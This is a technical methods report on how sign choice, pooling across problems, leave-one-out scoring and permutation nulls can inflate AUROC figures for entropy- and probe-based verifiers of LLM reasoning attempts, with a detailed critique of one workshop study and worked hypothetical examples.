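A permutation null shows what an evaluation would report if the scores had no connection with correctness. For a within-problem metric, the procedure is as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels among the attempts at each problem. Every problem keeps its number of correct attempts, so its difficulty does not change.
2. Rerun every step that uses labels, including fitting the weights, computing centroids, choosing the layer and choosing the sign.
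3. Compute the same summary as in the real evaluation, such as the median over problems.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how many of the shuffled results are at least as high as the real one. Adding 1 to this count and dividing by the number of repetitions plus 1 gives a p-value.

The value expected by chance is above 0.5 because direction-agnostic AUROC can't fall below 0.5. With 1,000 shuffles per problem, Chi found a null of about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama on hard problems. The formula for noise gives the same values for problems with six and ten correct attempts out of 64, respectively, which are plausible counts for hard problems.

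If a researcher shuffles the labels but keeps the scores from a probe or centroid fitted to the real labels, the null accounts for the choice of sign but not for the fitting. If the explanation for first-token entropy is right, a null that repeated the leave-one-out step would be well above 0.60. A researcher can keep the scores only if they were computed without labels, as with raw entropy.

Shuffling labels within each problem preserves the link between the problem and its pass rate. The null for a pooled AUROC can then be far above 0.5, and the gap between it and the AUROC on the real labels reflects information about the attempts. Shuffling across the whole data set would break that link, so a score that tracked only difficulty would beat the null.

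A direction-agnostic AUROC above the null is evidence of some separation, but the margin is a poor measure of how much. In the example with a true AUROC of 0.60, the direction-agnostic average is 0.62 and the null is 0.59, so the margin is 0.03 even though the score is 0.10 better than chance. Similarly, in Chi's results on Qwen, a verifier that summarises how entropy changes over the answer had a direction-agnostic AUROC of 0.602, level with the null, although its fixed-direction AUROC was 0.595. Subtracting the null can therefore hide a usable signal, and fixed-direction AUROC is the better estimate of performance.

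A null can also control for other properties of the answers, such as length. Project Navi's *pilot findings* compare a statistic of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, for correct and incorrect answers. In a pilot with nine incorrect answers, positive differences outnumbered negative ones by 4.6 to 1. In a replication with 400 samples, 83.4% of the differences were negative. Choosing a sign from the pilot would have been a mistake, but the replication did not establish the direction either. A test that matched correct and incorrect answers on length and shuffled labels within the matched pairs gave a p-value of 0.96, so answer length could account for the negative direction.

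### Settling the sign in advance

The meaning of a score often determines its sign. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models chains of arithmetic questions and inserted a wrong answer to an earlier question into some of the chains. Before comparing six token statistics as detectors of the inserted error, they set each statistic's sign so that a higher value should indicate an error. Maximum token entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 for the instruct models shown, but 0.308 for Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning.

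A direction-agnostic table would have listed the second value, 0.308, as 0.692 and hidden the reversal. Goel and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning suppresses visible uncertainty. They call values below 0.5 non-predictive in one place and anti-predictive in another, and "anti-predictive" is more accurate for 0.308. If the reversal also appeared on new problems, low entropy would be a usable warning sign for that model, but a single rule for all the models would fail.

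When it is unclear from a score's meaning whether high or low values should indicate success, researchers can use training problems to choose the sign. The follow-up experiments in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* compute the direction of a difference-of-means probe from problems other than those being tested, so a high score means "more like a passing attempt" before the test labels are used.

Learning the sign by cross-validation introduces its own bias. In the earlier example, the score has an AUROC of 0.7 on exactly half of the problems and 0.3 on the rest. If one problem is held out at a time and it has an AUROC of 0.7, most of the remaining problems have 0.3, so the learned sign is wrong for it. The reverse happens when the held-out problem has 0.3. Every problem then scores 0.3, although neither sign is better overall. Larger folds weaken this effect, but a learned-sign AUROC slightly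 below 0.5, such as Chi's 0.47, does not show that the reversed score would work.

### When either sign is acceptable

Direction-agnostic AUROC suits exploratory work to find out whether a score separates correct from incorrect attempts at all. A researcher who looked only for high entropy in wrong answers would miss a model whose wrong answers have low entropy. The AUROC then needs to be compared with a permutation null, and any claim about a verifier needs a second test on new problems with the sign fixed.

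Some probes have no sign to begin with. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The method turns each yes–no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the word. The probe then converts the two hidden states into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over questions of

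(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.1 to every false one has a loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that swaps the two values. Training therefore cannot determine whether a high or a low score means "true".

Burns and colleagues resolve this by taking the higher of the two possible accuracies on each test set. Most of their test sets have 400 examples, half with each label, so the accuracy of a useless probe would rise from 50% to about 52% on average. Contrast-consistent search had an average accuracy of 71.2%, which is far too high for the choice of sign to explain. The choice could explain more of its lead over asking the model directly, which scored 67.2%, because the direct method gets no choice of sign. Choosing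 the sign can add up to about two points on data sets where the probe is close to chance, but it adds nothing where the probe works well.

The choice matters more for tests of transfer, in which Burns and colleagues train the probe on one data set and apply it to another. They take good transfer as evidence that a model may represent truth the same way across tasks. But if the sign is chosen separately for each test set, a direction that points to truth in one task and to falsehood in another counts as a success in both. A stricter test would choose the sign on one data set and keep it for the rest.

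Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" produces a false statement, so whichever group the probe puts it in is the false group. They offer this as a solution in principle, and it works only if the model can represent such compound statements. It is simpler to use a few labelled examples from outside the test set. For a probe with 71% accuracy, 25 examples would identify the right sign about 99% of the time (calculated for this report).

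Even a probe with the right sign may not measure the model's knowledge of what is true. Contrast-consistent search removes the difference between "yes" and "no" and assumes that the most prominent remaining difference between the statements is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that it may be some other feature. A probe that separates the statements under either sign therefore still needs tests on data where truth and the likely alternatives differ.

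### The default in pROC

A researcher can report a direction-agnostic AUROC without intending to. In pROC, a widely used R package, the function that builds the ROC curve has a `direction` setting that defaults to "auto", which finds the group with the higher median score and sets the sign accordingly (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2025, *Package {pROC}*). In the documentation's example, swapping the two labels gives exactly the same curve. When the direction is set explicitly, the same swap gives an AUROC below 0.5.

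The automatic rule compares medians, so it usually, but not always, picks the sign with the higher AUROC. As a result, randomised data will give an AUROC above 0.5 on average, as pROC's *Frequently asked questions* confirm. Robin and colleagues warn that with resampled or randomised data the default leaves the curves "biased towards higher AUC values", and they advise setting the direction explicitly. Since version 1.15.0, released in June 2019, pROC has printed a message when it chooses the direction, but users can turn the message off.

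The effect depends on how the researcher calls the function. Calling it once on the whole test set sets one sign for all problems, while calling it separately on each problem allows the sign to differ between problems. If each problem has eight correct attempts out of 64, averaging the per-problem results gives a useless verifier an AUROC of about 0.59.

In a permutation test, the direction also has to be set the same way for the reported AUROC and the shuffled ones. If the reported AUROC used the automatic sign but the shuffled ones used a fixed sign, the null distribution would be centred on 0.5 and too many useless scores would appear significant. Fixing the sign in advance for both is the cleaner solution.

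Comparisons between two verifiers need the same check, because the automatic rule may reverse one score and not the other. When the two curves have different directions, pROC by default replaces its usual significance test, DeLong's, with a bootstrap. Robin and colleagues call DeLong's test "spurious" in that case, but the package will still run it, with a warning, if the user asks for it.

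## One study that varied all three choices

In a poster for the AI for Math workshop at ICML 2026, Chi scored the same attempts under several evaluation protocols and concluded that the protocol can change AUROC more than the choice of verifier does. The results support this for the choice of sign, but they do not show that pooling inflates AUROC. Some of the highest within-problem figures may come from the leave-one-out step.

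### Attempts, problems and verifiers

The results come from two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each attempted 400 mathematics problems 64 times. Qwen was right on 55.3% of its attempts and Llama on 39.3%. Chi lists a third model, Qwen3-32B, but gives no results for it. The entry for that model lists about 11,700 attempts at 365 or more problems, which is at most 32 attempts per problem, not the 64 in the design.

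Chi sorted the 400 problems into easy, medium and hard by how often Llama solved them, and used the same groups for Qwen. Most of the analysis covers only the hard problems with at least two correct and two incorrect attempts, which are 62 of the 140 for Qwen and 64 for Llama. A majority vote solved 3.6% of the 140 problems with Llama's attempts and 27.1% with Qwen's. At least one of the 64 attempts per problem was correct on 55.0% of the 140 for Llama and 52.9% for Qwen, so a perfect verifier would have helped both models a great deal.

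The twelve verifiers need no extra model calls. Seven are single numbers: the mean, standard deviation and slope of token entropy, the entropy of the first token, the entropy of the final token, the mean over the last 10% of tokens, and the length of the answer. One is a linear score that Chi calls "top-5 linear". The other four describe the entropy sequence in more detail:

- A path signature summarises the shape of the curve of entropy against position in 15 numbers.
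- An optimal-transport score compares the distribution of an attempt's token entropies with the average distributions of correct and incorrect attempts.
- A Fourier score uses the strength of the four slowest oscillations in the sequence.
- A Markov score sorts entropies into four levels and counts the moves between them.

Chi scores each path signature by its distance from the leave-one-out centroids of the correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. This requires correctness labels for up to 63 other attempts at that problem. A system working on a new problem would not have these labels, so the result measures how well the signature separates correct from incorrect attempts, not how well a deployed verifier would perform.

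### Results with and without a free sign

Chi gives both direction-agnostic and fixed-direction AUROC for five of the twelve verifiers. The direction-agnostic figures are medians over the hard mixed problems.

| Verifier | Qwen, either sign | Qwen, fixed sign | Llama, either sign | Llama, fixed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path signature | 0.602 | 0.595 | 0.673 | 0.597 |
| Optimal transport | 0.650 | 0.577 | 0.605 | 0.576 |
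| Final-token entropy | 0.720 | 0.470 | 0.747 | 0.481 |
| First-token entropy | 0.726 | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.500 |
| Mean entropy | 0.655 | 0.533 | 0.654 | 0.479 |

With either sign allowed, all twelve verifiers score between 0.60 and 0.75, against a permutation null of about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama. Chi reports the excess over the null as 0.05 to 0.15 in the paper's text but as 0.00 to 0.17 in the conference abstract. The abstract's range matches the table, where the path signature on Qwen is level with the null and final-token entropy on Llama is 0.17 above it. Chi does not state whether the null is a mean or a median over problems. For noise, the median would be about 0.015 lower than the mean, which matters for the verifiers closest to the null.

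Fixing the sign reverses the order. Final-token entropy drops from the top of the table to slightly below chance, and the path signature, which had the lowest figure on Qwen, has the highest fixed-direction figure on both models. Chi writes that fixing the sign lowers the figures for single statistics by 0.02 to 0.27 and those for the two distance-based verifiers by 0.03 to 0.07, but in the table the ranges are 0.12 to 0.27 and 0.01 to 0.08.

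Chi also suggests that a verifier with a direction-agnostic AUROC of 0.72 can meaningfully improve best-of-n selection, but that doesn't follow, because this AUROC is computed by choosing the score's sign after seeing which attempts are correct. On a problem with a 10% pass rate and two attempts to choose from, a verifier with a fixed-direction AUROC of 0.597, the highest in the table, would raise the chance of returning a correct attempt from 10% to 11.7%. Final-token entropy on Qwen would lower it to 9.5%.

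The Fourier and Markov scores are missing from the fixed-direction results, although they could have been the best of all. Their direction-agnostic AUROCs were between 0.627 and 0.680, and Chi reports flip rates of 0.0% for them on both models. If those rates are exact, the intended sign was right on every problem, and the fixed-direction AUROCs would be the same. But even a score with a true AUROC of 0.63 should fall below 0.5 by chance on about eight of Qwen's 62 problems. In-sample scoring is one possible cause of the 0.0% flip rates, because centroids that include the scored attempt would almost never give an AUROC below 0.5. However, Chi labels these results leave-one-out.

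Chi also trained a small neural network on six features. With all attempts at a problem kept in the same fold, its AUROC on hard problems was 0.660 for Qwen and 0.726 for Llama, and above 0.80 on easy ones. Training sets the direction of the network's score, so these would be by far the best fixed-direction results in the study if they compare attempts at the same problem. Chi does not specify whether they do, and if they pool attempts across problems, differences in difficulty could account for part of them.

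### Is the sign of token confidence unstable?

Chi attributes the collapse of final-token entropy to the way its relation with correctness changes from problem to problem. Other studies found a more consistent sign across problems for related scores. In *REWIND*, incorrect responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had higher mean entropy than correct ones on 88% of the questions that had both. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, used one sign for all problems from the start. The study sampled 16 attempts per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and scored each attempt by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. Within-problem AUROC was 0.585 on the 31 mixed problems from MATH500 and 0.625 on the 96 from GSM8K.

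Mallappa also reports AUROCs below 0.5 without flipping them. Rapid fluctuation in confidence had an AUROC of 0.38 on one benchmark and 0.39 on the other, because confidence fluctuated more in incorrect attempts than in correct ones.

The main confidence score seems to get its stable sign from attempt length. Ranking attempts from shortest to longest gave 0.715 and 0.636, at least as good as confidence. When Mallappa removed the linear effect of log length, confidence fell to 0.486 and 0.520. In Chi's data, length had no consistent direction, with flip rates of 63% for Qwen and 50% for Llama. Neither of those models writes the long reasoning that Mallappa studied, so both results can be right.

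### The comparison of protocols

Chi compares leave-one-out, in-sample and pooled evaluation for two verifiers on the hard problems. The columns below put the fixed-direction figures next to them.

| Verifier and model | Leave-one-out, either sign | In-sample | Pooled | Within-problem, fixed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token entropy, Qwen | 0.720 | 0.588 | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Final-token entropy, Llama | 0.747 | 0.579 | 0.571 | 0.481 |
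| Path signature, Qwen | 0.626 | 0.685 | 0.538 | 0.595 |
| Path signature, Llama | 0.678 | 0.742 | 0.636 | 0.597 |

Chi says the first and third columns differ because pooling lets a verifier exploit difficulty. But that would make the pooled figure higher, and it is lower in all four rows, by 0.04 to 0.18. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found higher figures across questions than within them for every score and model. According to the conference abstract, entropy-based verifiers with apparent AUROCs above 0.80 fall to between 0.60 and 0.75 under control, but the highest pooled or in-sample figure in the paper's tables is 0.742.

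The first column also uses a free sign, and neither the paper nor the project page where Chi presents the study specifies how the pooled and in-sample columns treat sign, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from pooling. If the pooled column uses one sign for all attempts, the fairer comparison is with the last column. Pooling then raises AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09 in three rows and lowers it by 0.06 in the fourth. The problems also come from a single difficulty tier, so they vary less in difficulty than all 400 would, which leaves less room for pooling to inflate AUROC.

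In-sample scoring raised the path signature's AUROC by about 0.06 on both models. An increase is expected for a verifier that fits centroids. With six correct and 58 incorrect attempts, 15 independent noise features would reach about 0.88 in-sample (an original calculation), so the signature's features are probably strongly correlated. The size of the gain is uncertain because it is measured from leave-one-out AUROCs of 0.626 and 0.678, while Chi's main results give 0.602 and 0.673 for what appears to be the same evaluation. Using those values, the gains would be 0.08 and 0.07.

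For final-token entropy, in-sample scoring lowered AUROC by 0.13 on Qwen and 0.17 on Llama. This is harder to explain because nothing is fitted, so the entropy of an attempt's final token is the same whether or not the attempt belongs to a reference set.

### Leave-one-out combined with a free sign

Leave-one-out scoring can push a useless verifier's AUROC far below 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.23 for logistic regressions trained on random data, but 0.48 each for random forests and a nearest-neighbour model. The bias therefore depends heavily on the type of model.

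Scoring each of those logistic regressions with whichever sign gave the higher AUROC would have produced an average AUROC of at least 0.77, even though the data contained no signal.

This combination may have caused Chi's results for first-token entropy, and it could also have produced the figures for final-token entropy. The leave-one-out and in-sample results differ, so the scoring must include a step that uses labels, presumably the centroids in Chi's protocol. Entropy is a single number, so each centroid is just a class mean. Suppose the score is an attempt's distance from the incorrect mean minus its distance from the correct mean, and the mean for the attempt's own class is computed without that attempt. The following original derivation assumes pure noise and many attempts.

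The two means then nearly coincide, so almost every attempt lies above both or below both. Let h be the share that lie above.

1. If two attempts lie on the same side, they would tie if the means were fixed. Leaving an attempt out moves its own class's mean slightly away from it. This lowers the score of the correct attempt and raises that of the incorrect one, so the correct attempt loses.
2. If they lie on opposite sides, the correct attempt wins only when it is on the side of the correct mean, which happens in a share h(1 − h) of all pairs.

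AUROC therefore approaches h(1 − h), which is at most 1/4, and direction-agnostic AUROC approaches 1 − h(1 − h), which is at least 3/4. The effect is weaker when only a few of 64 attempts are correct, because the two means then differ more.

Chi's values of 0.720 and 0.747 are close to 3/4, and three other results fit this explanation. The in-sample figures of 0.588 and 0.579 are about the same as the null, as expected for an uninformative score whose sign can be chosen freely. The fixed-direction figures are near 0.5. The flip rates are high, at 76% for Qwen and 94% for Llama, as expected if the bias makes the reversed sign look better on most problems.

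A flip rate of 94% points to a stable but reversed sign, which doesn't fit Chi's explanation that the sign varies between problems. If the distance from 0.5 were the same on flipped and unflipped problems, reversing the score once would give an AUROC of about 0.61 for Qwen and 0.72 for Llama. The learned sign did not achieve this. A leave-one-out artefact explains both the high flip rate and the failure of the learned sign.

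This explanation is incomplete. Mean entropy flipped on only 61% of problems, fewer than the derivation would suggest, and Chi does not describe how the leave-one-out step was applied to the single statistics.

Chi's direction-agnostic AUROC of 0.911 for P(True) could come from a strong verifier with a reversed sign or from the same artefact. Chi asked the model for a short true-or-false answer with no randomness, so the score may be just the verdict, in which case h is the share of attempts judged true. A judge that accepted a random 90% of attempts would approach a direction-agnostic AUROC of 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. The version with examples in the prompt flipped far less often and still reached 0.865, which suggests that its scores carry some real signal.

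Leaving out both attempts in each pair removes the bias, because the two attempts are then compared with the same centroids. If the labels are noise, each attempt is equally likely to score higher. Austin and colleagues propose a correction for trained models that needs less computation. Whenever they leave out one example, they also leave out a random example with the opposite label, which keeps the class balance constant. On random data, this brought logistic regression's average back to a value they could not distinguish from 0.5.

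### One imaginary verifier under each protocol

A hypothetical verifier shows how much results can differ between protocols even without these complications. Half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and each problem has 64 attempts. Every score includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, attempts at easy problems score 2 higher than attempts at hard ones, and correct attempts score 0.2 higher than incorrect attempts at the same problem.

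The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so a correct attempt whose average score is higher by m wins with probability Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For pooled AUROC with many problems, there are four kinds of pair:

| Correct attempt from | Incorrect attempt from | Share of pairs | Average lead m | Correct attempt wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 0.81 | 2.2 | 0.940 |
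| Easy problem | Easy problem | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.556 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.556 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 0.01 | −1.8 | 0.102 |

Multiplying each share by its win rate and adding up gives a pooled AUROC of 0.86.

Within a problem, only the lead of 0.2 matters, so fixed-direction AUROC is 0.56. For the direction-agnostic figure we also need the sampling noise. About six of the 64 attempts at each problem have the rarer label, which gives a standard error s of 0.125, and noise alone would average 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.60. With the true lead δ = 0.056 above 0.5, the average distance from 0.5 is

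0.80 s × exp(−δ²/(2s²)) + δ × (2Φ(δ/s) − 1) = 0.090 + 0.020 = 0.11,

so direction-agnostic AUROC is 0.61.

To see how much each figure depends on information about the attempt, we can remove the lead of 0.2 and repeat the calculation:

| Evaluation | The verifier | The same verifier without the lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Within-problem, fixed sign | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Within-problem, either sign | 0.61 | 0.60 |

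Only the fixed-direction row clearly separates a slightly useful verifier from a useless one. With 64 problems, it is about 3.6 standard errors above chance. The direction-agnostic figure is about one standard error above its null, so a study of Chi's size that used it would probably miss the signal.

The effects of these choices are also not additive. Comparing only pairs from the same problem lowers AUROC by 0.30, but allowing either sign at the same time offsets 0.05 of that drop. In-sample fitting and allowing either sign overlap even more. When the input is a single number, a difference-of-means probe fitted to each problem's own labels only chooses the sign, so allowing either sign afterwards adds almost nothing. Adding up separately measured effects could therefore count the same inflation twice.

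### Stated limits

Chi estimates that, with 62 to 64 problems per model, the study could reliably detect only AUROC differences of about 0.12 or more. On Llama's hard problems, none of the more complex verifiers differed significantly from the single statistics they were compared with. The overlap among the twelve verifiers therefore doesn't show that they are equally good. Chi also warns that the range of 0.60 to 0.75 applies only to simple features on hard mixed problems, so it is not a limit on what token statistics can contain.

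Restricting the analysis to mixed problems removed more than half of the hard tier, mostly problems the model almost never solves. All the problems are mathematical and have text answers, and Chi did not test models trained for extended reasoning. The comparisons with earlier work, including P(True), adapt the published methods rather than reproduce them exactly. Chi has released the evaluation scripts but not the large files of generated attempts, so recomputing the figures with a consistent sign would require generating new attempts.

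## Finding the three problems in a published result

A paper's text and tables are usually enough to tell which of the three problems could have inflated a figure. Released pass rates or scores can then show by how much.

### Questions for the text

1. What job is the verifier for? Selecting among attempts at one problem needs a within-problem metric. Triage, which means deciding which answers to trust and which to check, needs a metric that compares different problems. A common mismatch is a pooled AUROC offered as evidence for selection.
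2. How many attempts did the model make at each problem? With one attempt, within-problem AUROC does not exist. With more, its precision depends mainly on the number of mixed problems.
3. Did the researchers divide problems, attempts or single reasoning steps into training and test data? A "random 80/20 split" could mean any of these.
4. What did the researchers choose, and on which data? Besides the layer and threshold, they may have chosen the token position, the part of the answer to average over, or the share of low-scoring attempts to discard.
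5. When did they fix the sign? A trained classifier gets its sign from the training labels. For a raw statistic such as entropy, the paper needs to state which direction counts as success.

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used a preregistered layer and ten random splits that never put the same question in both the training and test sets. Its AUROC of 0.91 with a 7B model could still partly reflect question difficulty if that score compares responses to different questions.

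Even a within-problem AUROC can mislead if the attempts come from several models. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) studied predictors of whether a coding agent's run at a software issue will fail. A difficulty score for each issue had a pooled AUROC of 0.92 but a within-issue AUROC of 0.5, because every run at an issue gets the same score. The identity of the model that produced the run had a within-issue AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 and 0.61 for the two predictors based on the run itself. Adding one of these run-based predictors to model identity changed within-issue AUROC by −0.011 (95% interval −0.024 to 0.002). A reader should therefore check that each within-problem comparison uses attempts by a single model, or that the paper reports a model-identity baseline.

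### Signs in the tables

A best layer that changes from one data set to the next suggests that many layers perform about equally well or that the test sets are too small to rank them. Both conditions increase the inflation from picking the highest value. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, the peak layer in a later reconstruction of the layer curves differed from the original selection in five of six models. The peak AUROCs barely changed, from a range of 0.67–0.81 to 0.68–0.82. Researchers who choose the layer on separate data can see the same pattern, so it does not prove in-sample selection.

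If a table has many small cells and no AUROC below 0.5, the score's sign may have been chosen separately for each cell. Suppose a table has 20 independent cells, each with 20 correct and 20 incorrect attempts. A score with a true AUROC of 0.55 would fall below 0.5 in about 29% of cells, so the chance that no cell does is about one in a thousand (an original calculation). A useless score would average 0.57 if its sign were chosen in each cell to keep the AUROC at or above 0.5.

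When researchers keep the sign of a raw statistic fixed, its AUROC is often above 0.5 in some settings and below 0.5 in others. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used the entropy of the answer tokens as a confidence score, and for one model its AUROC was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. Small samples can also hide the true direction. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.857 in a pilot with 15 items, but 0.431 and 0.433 in two measurements with 96 items.

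Scoring a signal in either direction is not a problem if the paper says so clearly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which compares signals for finding relevant token positions, labels its figures "direction-adjusted" and tabulates the direction of every signal in every cell, so readers can see whether one direction would have worked throughout.

A missing question-only baseline matters whenever the AUROC is pooled. Bulut cites probe papers with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95 and found that none of them reports this baseline.

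The caption usually shows what an interval covers. A "±" over random seeds or repeated draws of attempts measures variation on a fixed set of problems. An interval computed from the number of attempts treats 64 attempts at one problem like attempts at 64 different problems. Both intervals are usually too narrow to support a claim about new problems.

### Checks that need data

The earlier formula gives the difficulty-only AUROC from pass rates alone. The result is too high if the rates come from few attempts. A researcher can get a second estimate by using half of the attempts at each problem to rank the problems and scoring that ranking on the other half. This estimate tends to be too low because the ranking is noisy. The true difficulty-only AUROC lies roughly between the two.

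If a pooled AUROC is clearly above this ceiling and in-sample fitting did not inflate it, the verifier uses information about the attempt. A pooled AUROC below the ceiling is inconclusive.

Even two summary figures give a lower bound on the ceiling. Many papers report the average accuracy of one attempt, often called mean@K, and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, pass@K. Suppose a rule rejects every attempt at the problems that the model never solved and accepts everything else. It accepts all correct attempts, and it rejects a share (1 − pass@K)/(1 − mean@K) of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy, which equals its AUROC, is therefore

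1/2 + (1 − pass@K) / (2(1 − mean@K)).

The rule is a question-only predictor, so the difficulty-only ceiling is at least this high (an original derivation).

Released scores allow more checks:

1. Compute within-problem AUROC. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives a complete recipe, which weights all mixed problems equally.
2. Compute pooled AUROC on the same mixed problems, so that a difference between the two figures does not come from using different problems.
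3. If the hidden states or other features are available, refit the verifier with a problem-grouped split, and choose layers and thresholds on the training side only.
4. Fix the sign on the training problems and apply it to all test problems.
5. Run the permutation null, repeating every step that uses labels.

A simple test can catch errors in the code for these checks. If we replace the verifier's score with a question-only predictor, within-problem AUROC must be exactly 0.5. A different result means the code handles ties incorrectly or mixes attempts from different problems.

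It helps to change one part of the published protocol at a time and record the AUROC after each change. Because the effects overlap, the order of the changes affects how much of the drop each one appears to cause, but it does not affect the final AUROC.

A permutation null can also repeat only part of the analysis. In its comparison with confidence scores, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* shuffled labels within problems 200 times and chose the layer again after each shuffle, but it did not refit the probes. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

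### Resampling whole problems

An interval for performance on new problems has to treat the problem as the unit. The problem-level bootstrap does this as follows:

1. Draw as many problems as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. Some problems appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Include all attempts at each drawn problem, with their scores and labels. A problem drawn twice counts as two separate problems.
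3. Recompute the reported figure. To compare two verifiers, compute both on the same draw and record the difference.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Campos and colleagues use 2,000 such draws. Scoring both verifiers on each draw is important because a draw with many hard problems may lower both AUROCs without changing the difference between them. The two AUROCs can therefore have wide, overlapping intervals even when the difference between them is clear.

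Accounting for the grouping of attempts by problem can make an interval much wider. Bulut reports a problem-level interval 0.063 wide for the leave-one-out pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, from 16,384 attempts at 64 questions. If we treated the attempts as independent and half of them were correct, the standard formula would give a width of about 0.009 (our calculation). Sampling more attempts at the same 64 questions would barely narrow the problem-level interval.

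Step 2 is easy to get wrong. The bootstrap in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* merged repeated draws of the same problem, so each problem counted at most once. The average then covers a random subset of about 63% of the problems. Its variance is 0.37/0.63, or 0.58, times the correct value, which makes intervals about 24% too narrow (an original derivation). The paper reports this error and bases no claims of significance on the intervals.

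The bootstrap does not correct for in-sample scoring. If the researchers chose the layer on the test problems, the bootstrap puts an interval around a figure that is already too high. If they refit the verifier within each draw, all copies of a problem must stay on the same side of the split, or the test data would contain exact copies of training attempts. With only 20 or 30 problems, the interval is approximate and often somewhat too narrow.

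### An invented abstract

This abstract is invented, but its claims are typical:

> We train a linear probe on a language model's hidden states to detect incorrect solutions. On 500 competition problems, with one sampled solution each, the best of 32 layers reaches an AUROC of 0.84. The probe can therefore choose the best of several solutions without an answer key.

The abstract does not mention the sign of the score or whether the probe was tested on held-out problems. The table shows how much each issue could contribute to the AUROC's 0.34 margin over chance. Its estimates assume that half of the solutions are correct.

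| Issue | Possible contribution |
|---|---|
| Pairs combine different problems | Up to 0.34 |
| Weights fitted to the same 500 problems | Up to 0.34 |
| Best of 32 layers | About 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Sign chosen once from the test labels | 0 |

By the earlier formula, difficulty alone could produce an AUROC of 0.84 if the pass rates of two randomly chosen problems differed by 34 percentage points on average, which is about the difference expected when pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reaching 0.84 does not require a perfect difficulty predictor, since Di Cicco's prompt-only probe scored higher than that on programming tasks.

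Whether in-sample fitting could explain the 0.84 figure depends on the kind of probe. A logistic regression with more features than problems would normally reach 1.00 on its own training data, so 0.84 suggests a holdout or strong regularisation. A difference-of-means probe is harder to judge because, with 250 solutions in each class and about 250 effective dimensions, it would reach 0.84 in-sample on pure noise.

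If the researchers did test the weights on other problems, the choice of layer matters much less. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.84 is about 0.018 here. Picking the best of 32 equally good layers would add about 0.04 to the measured AUROC if the layers were independent, and about 0.01 if their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.9.

The missing sign is harmless here. An AUROC of 0.84 on 500 problems is about 13 standard errors above chance, using the standard error for a useless score, so the sign would almost certainly be the same whether it was chosen on the test labels or on a separate set of problems. The researchers could not have chosen a sign for each problem, because each problem has only one attempt and so offers nothing to compare. Choosing a sign for each of many small topic groups would still be a concern.

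If the weights come from other problems, we can conclude that the score is useful for triage on a similar mix of problems. By Gulati and Wunder's formula, reviewing the lowest-scoring solutions first would catch about 65% to 67% of the errors, averaged over all review budgets, compared with 50% for a random order. This triage may not require any information from the solution, since a probe on the prompt alone might do equally well.

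The abstract gives no support for the claim about choosing the best solution, because its results don't show whether the verifier does more than track problem difficulty. Given two attempts at a problem with a 50% pass rate, a verifier that only tracks difficulty would choose a correct solution 50% of the time, while one whose within-problem AUROC was also 0.84 would do so 67% of the time.

A small follow-up with 16 attempts at each of 100 mixed problems could distinguish a within-problem AUROC of 0.6 from chance. The standard error at chance would be about 0.015 if half of the attempts at each problem were correct, and about 0.023 if only two were.

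### Four real papers

The text questions apply to four papers with very different verifiers. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* uses difference-of-means probes on models that write code. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how a model's hidden states change from the start to the end of its reasoning, and compare this with the average changes for correct and incorrect attempts.

In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on to the model. When a special token follows the reasoning so far, the add-on estimates the probability that the reasoning is correct. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) map how internal features contribute to each reasoning step and train a classifier, CRV, on statistics of the resulting graph. CRV flags wrong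 steps, so it scores each step rather than the whole attempt.

| Question | *A Heckler in the Hidden State* | Liang and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job that the metrics fit | Selection | Selection (reranking) and triage (accuracy) | Selection and early stopping | Finding wrong steps |
| Attempts per test problem | 5 to 8 | 64 | 256, used 128 at a time | Not stated |
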